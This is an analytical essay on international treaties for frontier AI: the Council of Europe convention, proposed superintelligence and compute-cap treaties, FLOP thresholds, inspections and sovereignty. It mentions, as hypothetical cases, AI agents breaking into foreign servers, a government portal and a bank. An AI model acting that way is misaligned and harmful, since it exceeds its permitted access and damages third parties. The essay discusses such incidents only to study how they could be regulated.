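The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024 to countries inside and outside Europe. Parties must apply their existing commitments on human rights, democracy and the rule of law to AI systems, from design to decommissioning. They must assess the risks, offer remedies to people whose rights an AI system significantly affects, and allow their authorities to ban or suspend particular uses.

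Under Article 3, parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. They must also address the risks from other private companies, either by applying the convention's main chapters to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare its choice by the time it ratifies.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces three of these declarations. Norway committed to applying the convention's main chapters to private companies. Ukraine chose to take other measures but did not name them. The EU will apply the chapters through its AI Act to companies that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU. Its declaration therefore covers an American developer with European customers, wherever the developer trains its models, but may well not cover a company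 in California whose unreleased agent, running there, breaks into a server in Lisbon.

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) traces the choice to a dispute between the EU and the United States. The European Commission wanted the convention to cover private companies unless a party opted out. American negotiators would accept binding rules only for government agencies and their contractors, because Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI companies and the Biden administration had little power to do so alone. Canada, Japan and Britain backed the American position, which largely prevailed, but the Commission got a requirement that each party declare its choice.

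Hoxtell expects the convention to be less effective because it exempts most private activity. This slightly overstates the legal exemption, because a party that declines to apply the main chapters to companies must still address the risks they pose, and would breach the convention if it did nothing. But the convention sets no minimum, so other parties could hardly prove that weak measures were inadequate. Civil society groups protested that most of the risks come from how private companies design and use AI. Companies had less to object to. Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part in the talks, but business attendance dropped considerably after the July 2023 draft came out.

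### Why the convention has no rule for frontier models

The negotiators wanted a convention that many states would sign and that new technology would not make outdated, so they wrote general principles and avoided naming types of AI. Governments also resisted detailed duties on research and development because they feared stifling innovation. Article 3 excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Since developers train systems before releasing them, this exclusion covers much of what a treaty on frontier developers would have to regulate.

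Article 3 also exempts activities that protect a state's national security. The United States argued against this exemption, but the European Commission had no mandate from EU governments to give it up. The exemption could cover a company that builds a model for an intelligence service, but normally not a commercial developer whose agent endangers another country's security, because that developer isn't protecting its own state.

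On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatures and one ratification for the convention. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Albania became the latest signatory a month later (Council of Europe, 2026, separate notice). The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states (Eunews). The EU is not a member state, so at least four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states. If the last of these ratified in December 2026, the convention would take effect in April 2027.

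China has not signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The United States and Britain signed it in September 2024 but have not ratified it. Until the United States ratifies it, the law of treaties requires the country only to refrain from defeating the convention's purpose, so it remains free to have no AI law.

### Four stricter proposals

The *superintelligence treaty* is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would prohibit work towards artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law and that their figures are best guesses.

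In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) propose a *compute-cap treaty* that would forbid AI systems developed using more than a certain number of floating-point operations (FLOP). In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review earlier proposals and outline a *conditional treaty* that would let developers continue unless government safety institutes find the risk unacceptable.

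*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the certification plan. An international body would check how well each country regulates AI, and its members would restrict trade with countries that fail. Only the proposed superintelligence and compute-cap treaties exist as full legal texts.

### Which state has to act

*Article I* of If Anyone Builds It's superintelligence treaty would require each party to prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". This clearly covers a host state, even if the developer is foreign. The word "jurisdictions" might also oblige a home state to stop its companies from training abroad, but a government that wanted a narrow duty could argue that the word covers only places it controls. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this doubt, at least for individuals, by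 expressly mentioning nationals.

In the compute-cap treaty's main prohibitions, each party "undertakes to prohibit" AI systems above the cap, without specifying whether the duty depends on territory, nationality or some other link to the state. A court would probably limit the duty to systems in the party's territory and perhaps those of its own companies.

Scholefield and colleagues do not name a connecting factor either, but they would make the parties ultimately responsible for enforcement. They would also require cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to report how much each customer uses. A host state could then learn of a large training run even if the developer did not disclose it.

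Trager and colleagues propose using trade to enforce AI standards. Their International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions rather than companies. To be certified, a country would need to have adopted international standards in its own law and be able to enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. A country can restrict imports in this way without authority over foreign developers, because it regulates only what crosses its own border.

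Governments usually hope that others will bear the cost of punishing a violator. Trager and colleagues therefore consider making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a government that did not apply them would risk losing its own. They concede that the system could break down if a few large markets left.

Trager and colleagues note that their proposed organisation would not need special treaty powers, since countries would seek certification out of self-interest. A country that failed certification would lose trade, and an affected state could close its market to it. But the country would not necessarily have broken a treaty, so the affected state might have no breach to complain of.

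### The computing thresholds

A computing threshold is the number of FLOP at which a duty begins. Treaty drafters favour thresholds based on computing power because governments can detect, count and withhold the necessary chips, and because models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable. OpenAI used about 3×10²³ FLOP (a 3 followed by 23 zeros) to train GPT-3 in 2020, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵.

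Scholefield and colleagues also discuss Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), which would reserve the largest permitted models for a joint international laboratory. The campaign group PauseAI wants regulation to start at 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold also used in the EU's AI Act.

| Text | Special rules begin | What the rules involve | Ban begins |
|---|---|---|---|
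| Council of Europe convention | No threshold | Depends on the party's declaration | No threshold |
| Superintelligence treaty (If Anyone Builds It) | 10²² FLOP | Report to an international agency before training | Above 10²⁴, or above 10²³ for post-training |
| Compute-cap treaty (Miotti) | Above 10²¹ | Developer must show adequate safeguards | Above 10²⁴ |
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Safety institutes decide | Audits of models, security and management | No fixed ban, but a pause if the risk is unacceptable |
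| Certification plan (Trager and colleagues) | Above 10²⁴, as an example | National licences | No fixed ban |
| TAISC | Above 10²³ | Joint international laboratory only | Above 2.5×10²⁵ |

A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would be very strict, since training GPT-4 took about twenty times that much compute. The compute-cap treaty is the strictest because it also prohibits possessing and using systems above the cap, while the superintelligence treaty mainly restricts new training. Unless the parties to the compute-cap treaty raised the cap or made an exception, they would have to switch off models that millions of people already use.

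The two treaties also count FLOP differently. Computers can store numbers with 32, 16 or fewer bits, and developers mostly train with 16 or fewer because it is faster. The compute-cap treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and has no rule for converting others, so a developer could argue that its 16-bit operations do not count. The superintelligence treaty closes this gap by counting either the operations' 16-bit equivalent or their total number in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher.

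### One training run under each text

Suppose that a private company uses 5×10²³ FLOP for pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of data. It then uses 2×10²³ FLOP for post-training, to teach the model to use tools. Both stages use 16-bit numbers. The total of 7×10²³ FLOP is a little over twice the compute used to train GPT-3.

Under the superintelligence treaty, the state must report a company's pre-training run to the treaty's International Superintelligence Agency before the run starts. The report must include all the training code and an estimate of the FLOP the run will use, and the state must give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the company may begin. The agency can monitor the run, demand copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it finds worrying capabilities.

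Under Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It*, a state must prohibit post-training that uses more than 10²³ FLOP, a lower limit than the treaty sets for other training. The treaty agency's Executive Council can make exceptions by a two-thirds vote, for purposes such as medical technology. The lower limit matters most for existing models, because the treaty classes any further training of a model that predates it as post-training.

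The limit produces an odd result in this example, because the agency could have approved the whole project if the company had put all 7×10²³ FLOP into pre-training. The company might also split its post-training into two runs of 10²³ FLOP. Neither would exceed the limit, and the draft has no express rule for adding them together.

Under the compute-cap treaty, the project falls between the lower threshold and the cap, provided that 16-bit operations count. The state must require the company to show that it follows appropriate safeguards, such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. If the finished model performed at human level across a wide variety of intellectual tasks, the state would have to prohibit it regardless of how many FLOP its training used.

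Under the conditional treaty, the state's obligations depend on the compute threshold the safety institutes choose. If they chose 10²³ FLOP, public bodies would test the model at intervals during development, and accredited private auditors could examine the company's security and management. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the company pause. If they chose 10²⁵ FLOP, the treaty would not require any audit of this company.

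The certification plan would probably not require a licence for the model, because the project stays below 10²⁴ FLOP. Trager and colleagues would also require licences for developers that use more than a certain amount of computing, which they do not specify, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. The company could stay below the data centre limit too, since a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their theoretical speed, would finish both stages in about three weeks.

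The requirements of the Council of Europe's AI convention do not depend on how much computation was used to train a model. A state that, like Norway, had chosen to apply the convention's main chapters to private companies would apply them once a company released its model, or earlier if testing could interfere with people's rights.

### Laws, agencies and inspections

The superintelligence treaty gives states the longest list of tasks. Within 120 days they would have to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, move it to a facility that the agency monitors, and register it. Pre-training the model in the example would take 16 H100s about a year at full theoretical speed, so even the developer of such a modest model would in practice have to use a registered facility. If a majority of the Executive Council approved an inspection of a suspected site, the state would have to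 let inspectors in within 24 hours.

States would also have to control AI research. Under Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It*, the agency would class work on better training methods or more efficient AI chips as either controlled or banned. Each party would have to monitor controlled research and stop anyone in its jurisdiction from doing banned research, and could not fund, teach or publish banned research itself. Article IX would require each party to have a domestic agency that explains these rules to researchers and penalises violations, with new statutes where necessary.

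In the United States, a ban on publishing algorithms would probably face a constitutional challenge on free speech grounds. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions a 1979 case about a publication that planned to reveal how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

The domestic agency in Article IX covers research but not training runs. For training runs, the draft specifies what states must forbid but not what powers their regulator needs or what penalties developers should face. A government could therefore ratify the treaty and prohibit large training runs in law without having any official who can check whether developers comply.

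The compute-cap treaty requires less of governments. Parties must declare where large concentrations of advanced chips are, protect whistleblowers, and regularly test an emergency plan for stopping a training run or withdrawing access to a dangerous model. The treaty sets no deadline for passing laws and does not require a national regulator, and the parties would still have to negotiate the creation of an international agency. Two ratifications would bring it into force, so it could take effect without binding any country that has AI developers.

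Trager and colleagues are more concerned with whether regulation works. The organisation they propose would probably assess results as well as laws, much as the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, grades countries on 11 outcomes. The count of national laws under the Chemical Weapons Convention does not measure results. Domestic regulators would deal with the developers. Trager and colleagues think this would worry governments less than visits by international inspectors, who might learn company secrets.

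Neither of the two full treaty texts sets a deadline for telling an affected state about an incident. Parties to the compute-cap treaty would have to report issues that threaten global security, but a break-in like the Medicare incident would be unlikely to qualify.

### A general duty to regulate

Article XI of the compute-cap treaty comes closest to a general duty to regulate. Each party "accepts the responsibility to impose its own regulations" on AI developers under its jurisdiction whose activities could pose national or global security threats. This duty does not depend on how much compute a developer uses. It would cover a small model that helps criminals attack power grids and, arguably, an internal agent that breaks into foreign government websites.

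However, the clause does not specify who decides whether an activity could pose a threat, or whether a threat to another country's national security counts. It also sets no deadline and no minimum standard for the regulation, so a statute with trivial fines might satisfy it, although voluntary promises would not.

The clause is also awkwardly placed. It is in an article on national regulations "beyond the scope of the treaty", after two paragraphs that preserve each state's freedom to adopt further rules. A reluctant government could point to the main obligations, where the parties "undertake" to act, and argue that this clause merely confirms its right to regulate. Miotti could meet most of these objections by moving the clause to the main obligations, mentioning threats to other states, and listing minimum measures such as a licence, a regulator and penalties.

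### Why thresholds go out of date

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months because of more efficient methods. At that rate, a company that used 7×10²³ FLOP a year from now would get a model as good as one that takes about 2×10²⁴ FLOP to train today. A training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow a model that it was meant to prevent.

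Developers can also get better results from a finished model without adding to its training FLOP, for example by using better prompts or letting it compute for longer before it answers. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should include computing after pre-training.

All the drafters expect limits to be revised, but at different speeds. Parties to the compute-cap treaty would meet in Geneva at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. Under the superintelligence treaty, the head of the agency could change a limit immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Fast revisions help only if states update their national laws promptly, which has been a problem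 under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Capabilities and incidents as triggers

A treaty could also regulate models according to what they can do, such as breaking into computers or helping to make biological weapons. This would cover small models that are dangerous and exempt large ones that are harmless. But regulators can test a model properly only once it exists, which is too late to decide whether a company may train it.

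The tests are also immature. According to Scholefield and colleagues, rewording the prompts can significantly change the results, and Britain's AI Security Institute does not think that tests can currently certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer exam questions about viruses but be unable to help an amateur make one.

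Most proposed treaties therefore use FLOP as a first filter and test only the models above the threshold. The superintelligence treaty also lets the agency test permitted models and use the results to revise its limits. Revising limits is probably the best use of capability tests for now, because a poor test would then lead to a badly placed threshold rather than the release of a model that everyone wrongly believed safe.

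An incident could also trigger obligations. If an agent broke into a foreign computer, the developer would have to report it and the regulator would have to review the developer's safeguards, whatever the size of the model. This trigger would suit the Medicare case, because a FLOP threshold does not measure an agent's internet access or its safeguards. Scholefield and colleagues recommend compulsory incident reports partly because people may support strict rules only after seeing concrete harm.

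Rules triggered by incidents cannot prevent the first disaster, and they fail if the developer does not notice what its agent has done. A treaty could use the amount of computation in a training run, measured in FLOP, to decide which developers need a licence before training. It could then apply the same rules to smaller models based on test results or incidents.

### A ban or a licence

The superintelligence treaty is meant to stop AI progress well short of superintelligence, because its drafters believe superintelligence would kill everyone and nobody knows how much further progress would produce it. They compare creating even one superintelligence to a mass nuclear exchange. They considered smaller steps that would keep a later halt possible, but advise against them because they think the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time.

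Miotti argues that companies know their systems could be highly dangerous but cannot stop racing each other, and that capabilities have advanced faster than safety research. The planned international agency could lift the cap he proposes once there was compelling evidence that human-level AI and superintelligence could be safe to build and use.

Trager and colleagues think governments could start licensing soon, because aviation and shipping already have international standards that national regulators enforce. They think every country would gain from protecting itself against harmful AI and keeping access to a large market. They limit their plan to civilian AI, where they expect serious risks to arise first, and think military agreements will take longer. Scholefield and colleagues propose audits that governments could introduce quickly, along with a power to stop development.

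The disagreement depends largely on whether regulators would recognise a dangerous model in time. If they would, a ban gives up useful models for little extra safety, but if not, a licence gives false assurance. Current tests are weak, which favours a ban but does not show that 10²⁴ FLOP is the right limit. Developers have released models far above it since 2023 without a catastrophe. The drafters could rightly reply that this proves little about more capable models, but the same reply would justify almost any limit.

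Bans and licensing are also closer in practice than they look. A ban with many exceptions would work much like licensing. Miotti and Wasil have argued elsewhere that developers should have to provide affirmative evidence of safety, and a licensing authority that demanded proof nobody could supply would in effect impose a ban.

Licensing has better political prospects, though not good ones. In the Council of Europe negotiations, the United States refused to accept even general principles as binding rules for private companies. Stricter treaties have some support in Europe. Members of the European Parliament voted by 405 to 133 for a non-binding resolution that calls, among other things, for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*.

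Governments that disagree about a ban could still agree on a duty to regulate, because a ban and a licensing system both require a regulator that knows who is training large models and can stop them. The treaty's annex could at first require a licence for training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP or more, and governments could replace this with a ban if the evidence of danger grew.

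## National sovereignty and the duty to regulate

Governments that object to international rules on AI usually appeal to national sovereignty. Sovereignty can mean a state's legal independence, its exclusive authority on its own territory, or its freedom to choose its own policies. A duty to regulate frontier developers would limit a state's freedom to choose its policies but not its legal independence. It would affect territorial authority only if a treaty imposing this duty also let foreign inspectors in.

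### Three meanings of sovereignty

*Legal independence* means that no other state can give a government orders. In 1931 the judge Dionisio Anzilotti wrote that an independent state has over it "no other authority than that of international law". On this view, even a heavy treaty duty does not make a state less independent unless it places the state under another government's command. For example, Australia would stay independent if it promised other countries that its parliament would pass certain laws for Australian companies, but it would lose independence if the US government could pass those laws itself.

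One aspect of sovereignty is a state's *exclusive authority on its territory*, which the *Lotus* judges protected when they barred states from enforcing their laws abroad. A duty to regulate relies on this authority, because the state's own officials license the developers, search their offices and collect the fines. International inspectors intrude on this authority, but lawfully, because the state has agreed to admit them.

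A duty to regulate limits a state's *freedom of policy*, which includes the right to decide whether to have an AI law at all. The UN Charter bars the organisation from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, apart from enforcement measures by the Security Council. But states can agree to make a domestic matter an international one. In a 1923 advisory opinion on French nationality decrees in Tunis and Morocco, the Permanent Court of International Justice called what counts as purely domestic "an essentially relative question". A government that has promised other states it will license AI developers can no longer object to them that licensing is a purely domestic matter.

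Unregulated developers may threaten the sovereignty of a state without an AI industry more than a treaty would. More than three quarters of the billion people who use America's leading AI platforms are outside the United States, according to *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, presented the figure as a success, but it also means that most users live in countries whose governments had little say in how the companies built those systems. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned the Security Council not to "cede our collective human and national sovereignty to companies", according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the debate.

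Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants to be able to cut off a developer's models in an emergency. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), she said in November 2026 that such a "kill switch" must be a condition of sale and that a developer should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank. Barbados could demand the switch from companies that sell there, but its market is small and they might leave. The switch also would not stop an agent from attacking the bank from a data centre in Texas. To prevent that, Barbados needs the United States to use its authority over its own territory.

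### The *Wimbledon* judgment

Lawyers who see no conflict between sovereignty and treaty duties usually cite the *Wimbledon* case of 1923. In 1921, a French company had chartered the British steamship *Wimbledon* to carry munitions to Danzig for Poland, whose war with Soviet Russia had not formally ended. German officials refused to let the ship through the Kiel Canal because Germany was neutral and its own orders banned such shipments. But the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to ships of all countries at peace with it.

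Germany argued that its sovereignty included a right to remain neutral, which a treaty could not take away. The Permanent Court rejected this by nine votes to three and ordered Germany to pay France about 140,000 francs. The judges accepted that the treaty seriously limited Germany's rights over the canal. But they did not regard a promise to act in a certain way as an abandonment of sovereignty, since "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". By the same reasoning, a government that promises to license its frontier developers is using its sovereignty, and it gets the other parties' promises in return.

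Germany, however, was hardly free to refuse the Treaty of Versailles, which it signed in June 1919 after the Allies threatened to resume the war. Today the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by an unlawful threat or use of force. At the conference that drafted the convention, a group of mostly African, Asian and Latin American states tried to extend this rule to economic and political pressure, but they got only a separate declaration condemning such pressure. A country that joined an AI treaty to avoid losing its supply of advanced chips would therefore almost certainly be bound by it.

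Even a state that consents freely may end up with more duties than it expected. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica the right to navigate Nicaragua's San Juan river for "comercio" (commerce). In 2009 the ICJ held that this covered carrying tourists, because governments that use a general term in a treaty without an end date must expect its meaning to develop. Nicaragua had argued for a narrow reading because the clause limited its sovereignty. The Permanent Court had accepted narrow readings of doubtful clauses in *Wimbledon*, but the ICJ declined to presume one. Terms like "frontier model" and "serious incident" in an AI treaty could expand in the same way, so a government that agreed in 2027 to license three companies might have to license its universities too by 2035.

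The *Wimbledon* argument therefore rebuts the claim that a duty to regulate is incompatible with sovereignty. It does not show that the bargain is fair or that its burdens will stay the same, so treaty drafters use several devices to limit what a state gives up.

### Leaving the means to national law

The mildest option is to fix the result and let each party choose the method. Under EU directives, for example, member states must achieve a set result but choose the form of the law. An AI treaty could require each state to have an official who can stop a dangerous training run within an hour, and let the state decide whether that official is a minister, a judge or an independent regulator. A federal state could give the task to its provinces.

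Governments may use their freedom over how to regulate to do very little. The Council of Europe's AI convention allows this by accepting "other appropriate measures" for private companies. Requiring a specific result reduces this risk more than requiring a long list of institutions, because other parties can check whether an official with the necessary power exists and has ever used it.

### National-security exceptions

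Most governments would want an exception for national security, and its wording would determine who decides when it applies. A 1956 treaty between the United States and Nicaragua allowed each party to take measures "necessary" to protect its essential security interests. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the ICJ decided for itself what was necessary and found that mining Nicaraguan ports and imposing a trade embargo were not. It contrasted the treaty's wording with that of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which exempts action that a state "considers necessary", a type of exception lawyers call self-judging.

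A state that relies on a self-judging exception may still face some review. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods passing through its territory, and in 2019 a World Trade Organization panel examined whether an emergency in international relations existed. The panel left the choice of measures largely to Russia, subject to good faith, and found in Russia's favour. The United States had argued that the panel could not review the matter. In 2022, after panels ruled against US steel and aluminium tariffs, the United States declared that it would not cede decisions about its essential security to WTO panels.

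An exception in these terms could make an AI treaty ineffective, because governments regard frontier AI itself as a security interest. Suppose an American developer discovers that its agent has broken into a foreign ministry through an unknown software flaw. The treaty requires a warning to the ministry, but an American intelligence service wants to keep the flaw secret for its own use. Under a self-judging exception, the United States could withhold the warning, and the ministry would probably never learn that there was anything to contest.

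Drafters could limit the national security exception to systems that the armed forces or intelligence services develop or run, so that a developer's commercial work stays covered even if it also has defence contracts. They could also exclude incident warnings from the exception and require a state to notify the other parties whenever it invokes the exception. An exception this narrow might not satisfy the United States, whose statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention itself has no such exception.

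### Inspections that protect the model

Governments have reason to fear that inspections will be used for espionage. In 1999, American officials acknowledged that US intelligence agents had worked among the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq. A stolen copy of an AI model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) could be worth more than anything in a chemical plant.

The Chemical Weapons Convention balances these interests through "managed access". One party can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another. The host may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off computers, but must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. An AI inspection would fail if the computers were logged off, so inspectors could instead test the model on site, on the developer's own machines, and leave with only the results.

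Inspectors would also need to know that the developer had shown them the right model. A cryptographic hash can help. It is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it changes completely if anyone alters even one weight. The developer registers the hash when it receives its licence, and inspectors later compare it with the hash of the model they test. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash. The company could still have a second, unregistered model, so inspectors would also need records of what its chips had been doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save hashes of the weights during training, so that inspectors could check a developer's account of the run. Governments have not yet used such a system for a treaty.

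### Thresholds that experts can change

A fixed computing threshold soon goes out of date, but a state that lets other governments change it gives up some control over its own law. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer offers a compromise. A two-thirds vote of its parties, including majorities of both developing and developed countries, can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, and the new limits bind even the parties that voted against them. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties to an AI treaty could likewise vote, on expert advice, to move the threshold within a set range, perhaps 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and require new consent for anything outside it.

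Under some treaties, a state can opt out of a change by objecting in time. Such opt-outs protect sovereignty better but may exempt the states the change is aimed at. When the International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, Norway objected, and it still hunts whales lawfully on that basis. If the United States and China could opt out of a lower threshold, the change would mostly bind countries that have no frontier developers.

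### Leaving the treaty

A withdrawal clause is the strongest protection for a state that fears a treaty will change for the worse. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and claimed that the withdrawal took effect the next day, because it had served most of the notice period in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

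The Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA) describes arms control as at a low ebb, noting that the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 and that Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. By contrast, no party has left the Chemical Weapons Convention, although it requires only 90 days' notice to withdraw. Being able to leave easily may also persuade a hesitant government to join.

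Three months' notice of withdrawal would probably be too short for an AI treaty, because a government could let its developers prepare a forbidden training run and start it soon after leaving. A year's notice would give the other parties time to react. The treaty could also require inspections and incident warnings to continue for models trained while the state was a party. After withdrawing, the state would still have whatever duty it already owed under customary law to prevent harm abroad.

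### The American position

On 24 September 2025 Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert centralised control over AI. According to the United Nations transcript, he preferred to rely on "the independence and sovereignty of nations" and dismissed existential risk as an ideological fixation. The United States also told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that attempts to control AI through the UN were "counterproductive".

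Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, replied that the Americans had misrepresented the UN's role. According to the Greek site Infocom, he said that regulation remains with governments, within their sovereign jurisdictions, and that the UN only provides a place to cooperate. Infocom also reports that the day before Kratsios's speech, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his government would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. So even then the United States did not object to every international arrangement involving AI.

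In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios repeated the rejection and argued that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people. A duty to regulate is largely compatible with that view, since national officials would write and enforce the rules. It does not answer his other objections, which are that a focus on speculative risks holds back competition and that governments should not sacrifice "national self-determination" to international efforts. If a treaty required the United States to license OpenAI, American officials would administer the licences, but the US government could no longer choose to have none.

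American policy has since become more open to cooperation on particular dangers, though not to general rules. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues and said talks with allies about certain security threats were continuing. In September Trump again rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Days later his government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

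### China and the dialogue

China supports a larger role for the UN. Its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the Security Council in 2025 that the UN should be central to AI governance, that AI must remain under human control, and that governments should base rules on broad consensus. According to the UN transcript, he also criticised countries that stretch the concept of national security and cut supply chains, evidently a reference to American controls on chip exports. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that the Chinese leadership sees UN governance as a way to counter America's lead and gain influence.

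Ma did not offer other countries a right to complain if China failed to regulate a Chinese developer. Requiring broad consensus would also let China block rules it dislikes. China's position is therefore closer to the American one than the two governments' speeches suggest, since both want to keep control over their own companies.

China called its dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue's aims included sharing methods for testing advanced models and setting up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After the meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always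 be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. It also quotes Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation" at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

The alert channel could be valuable, because each government would learn of some incidents before they led to a crisis. But it is an arrangement between two home states, so Australia would not have received a warning through it about the Medicare portal. Nothing the two governments have announced requires either of them to license or inspect a developer.

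### Calls for a common framework

Other governments have gone further but have not yet accepted binding duties. On 21 September 2026, the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, released a joint statement, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. According to *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, the statement asks developers to test their systems before release and give independent evaluators access, and asks governments to build common safety standards and explore a new international institution. The column reports that 20 countries and the EU support the statement, including Germany, Kenya and Singapore, and that the United States, China and India did not sign. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, puts the number of countries at 22 and names Norway as a joint leader.

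Seven weeks later President Emmanuel Macron of France brought governments and companies together for the Paris Call. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Developers promise to set up ways of shutting their systems down, and policymakers promise to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Bessent attended the meeting for the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The promise on cross-border damage is the closest the Paris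 Call comes to a duty to regulate, but a government could keep it without entitling victims to any compensation.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on states "to develop within the next year" a framework for AI risk management with independent oversight (*UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, The Times of Israel, 2026). Speaking to reporters afterwards, he asked them only to "begin discussions", according to allAfrica. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that cannot afford these measures. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline.

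Guterres has tried to answer the sovereignty objection in advance. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he wanted to strengthen national approaches without assuming a one-size-fits-all model. Such a framework would only slightly limit states' freedom to set their own policy, and it will not create a legal duty if it remains a set of principles.

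When governments held the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, already thought binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*. That would leave what he called "national frameworks applied globally" and company policies that users abroad have to accept. This is a poor form of sovereignty for a country like Barbados. Without a treaty, it keeps full legal freedom to set policy, but the rules that matter most come from Washington, Beijing or Brussels.

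### The security case against AI arms control

Some critics think a treaty would damage national security even if it formally respected sovereignty. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this argument about the United States in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

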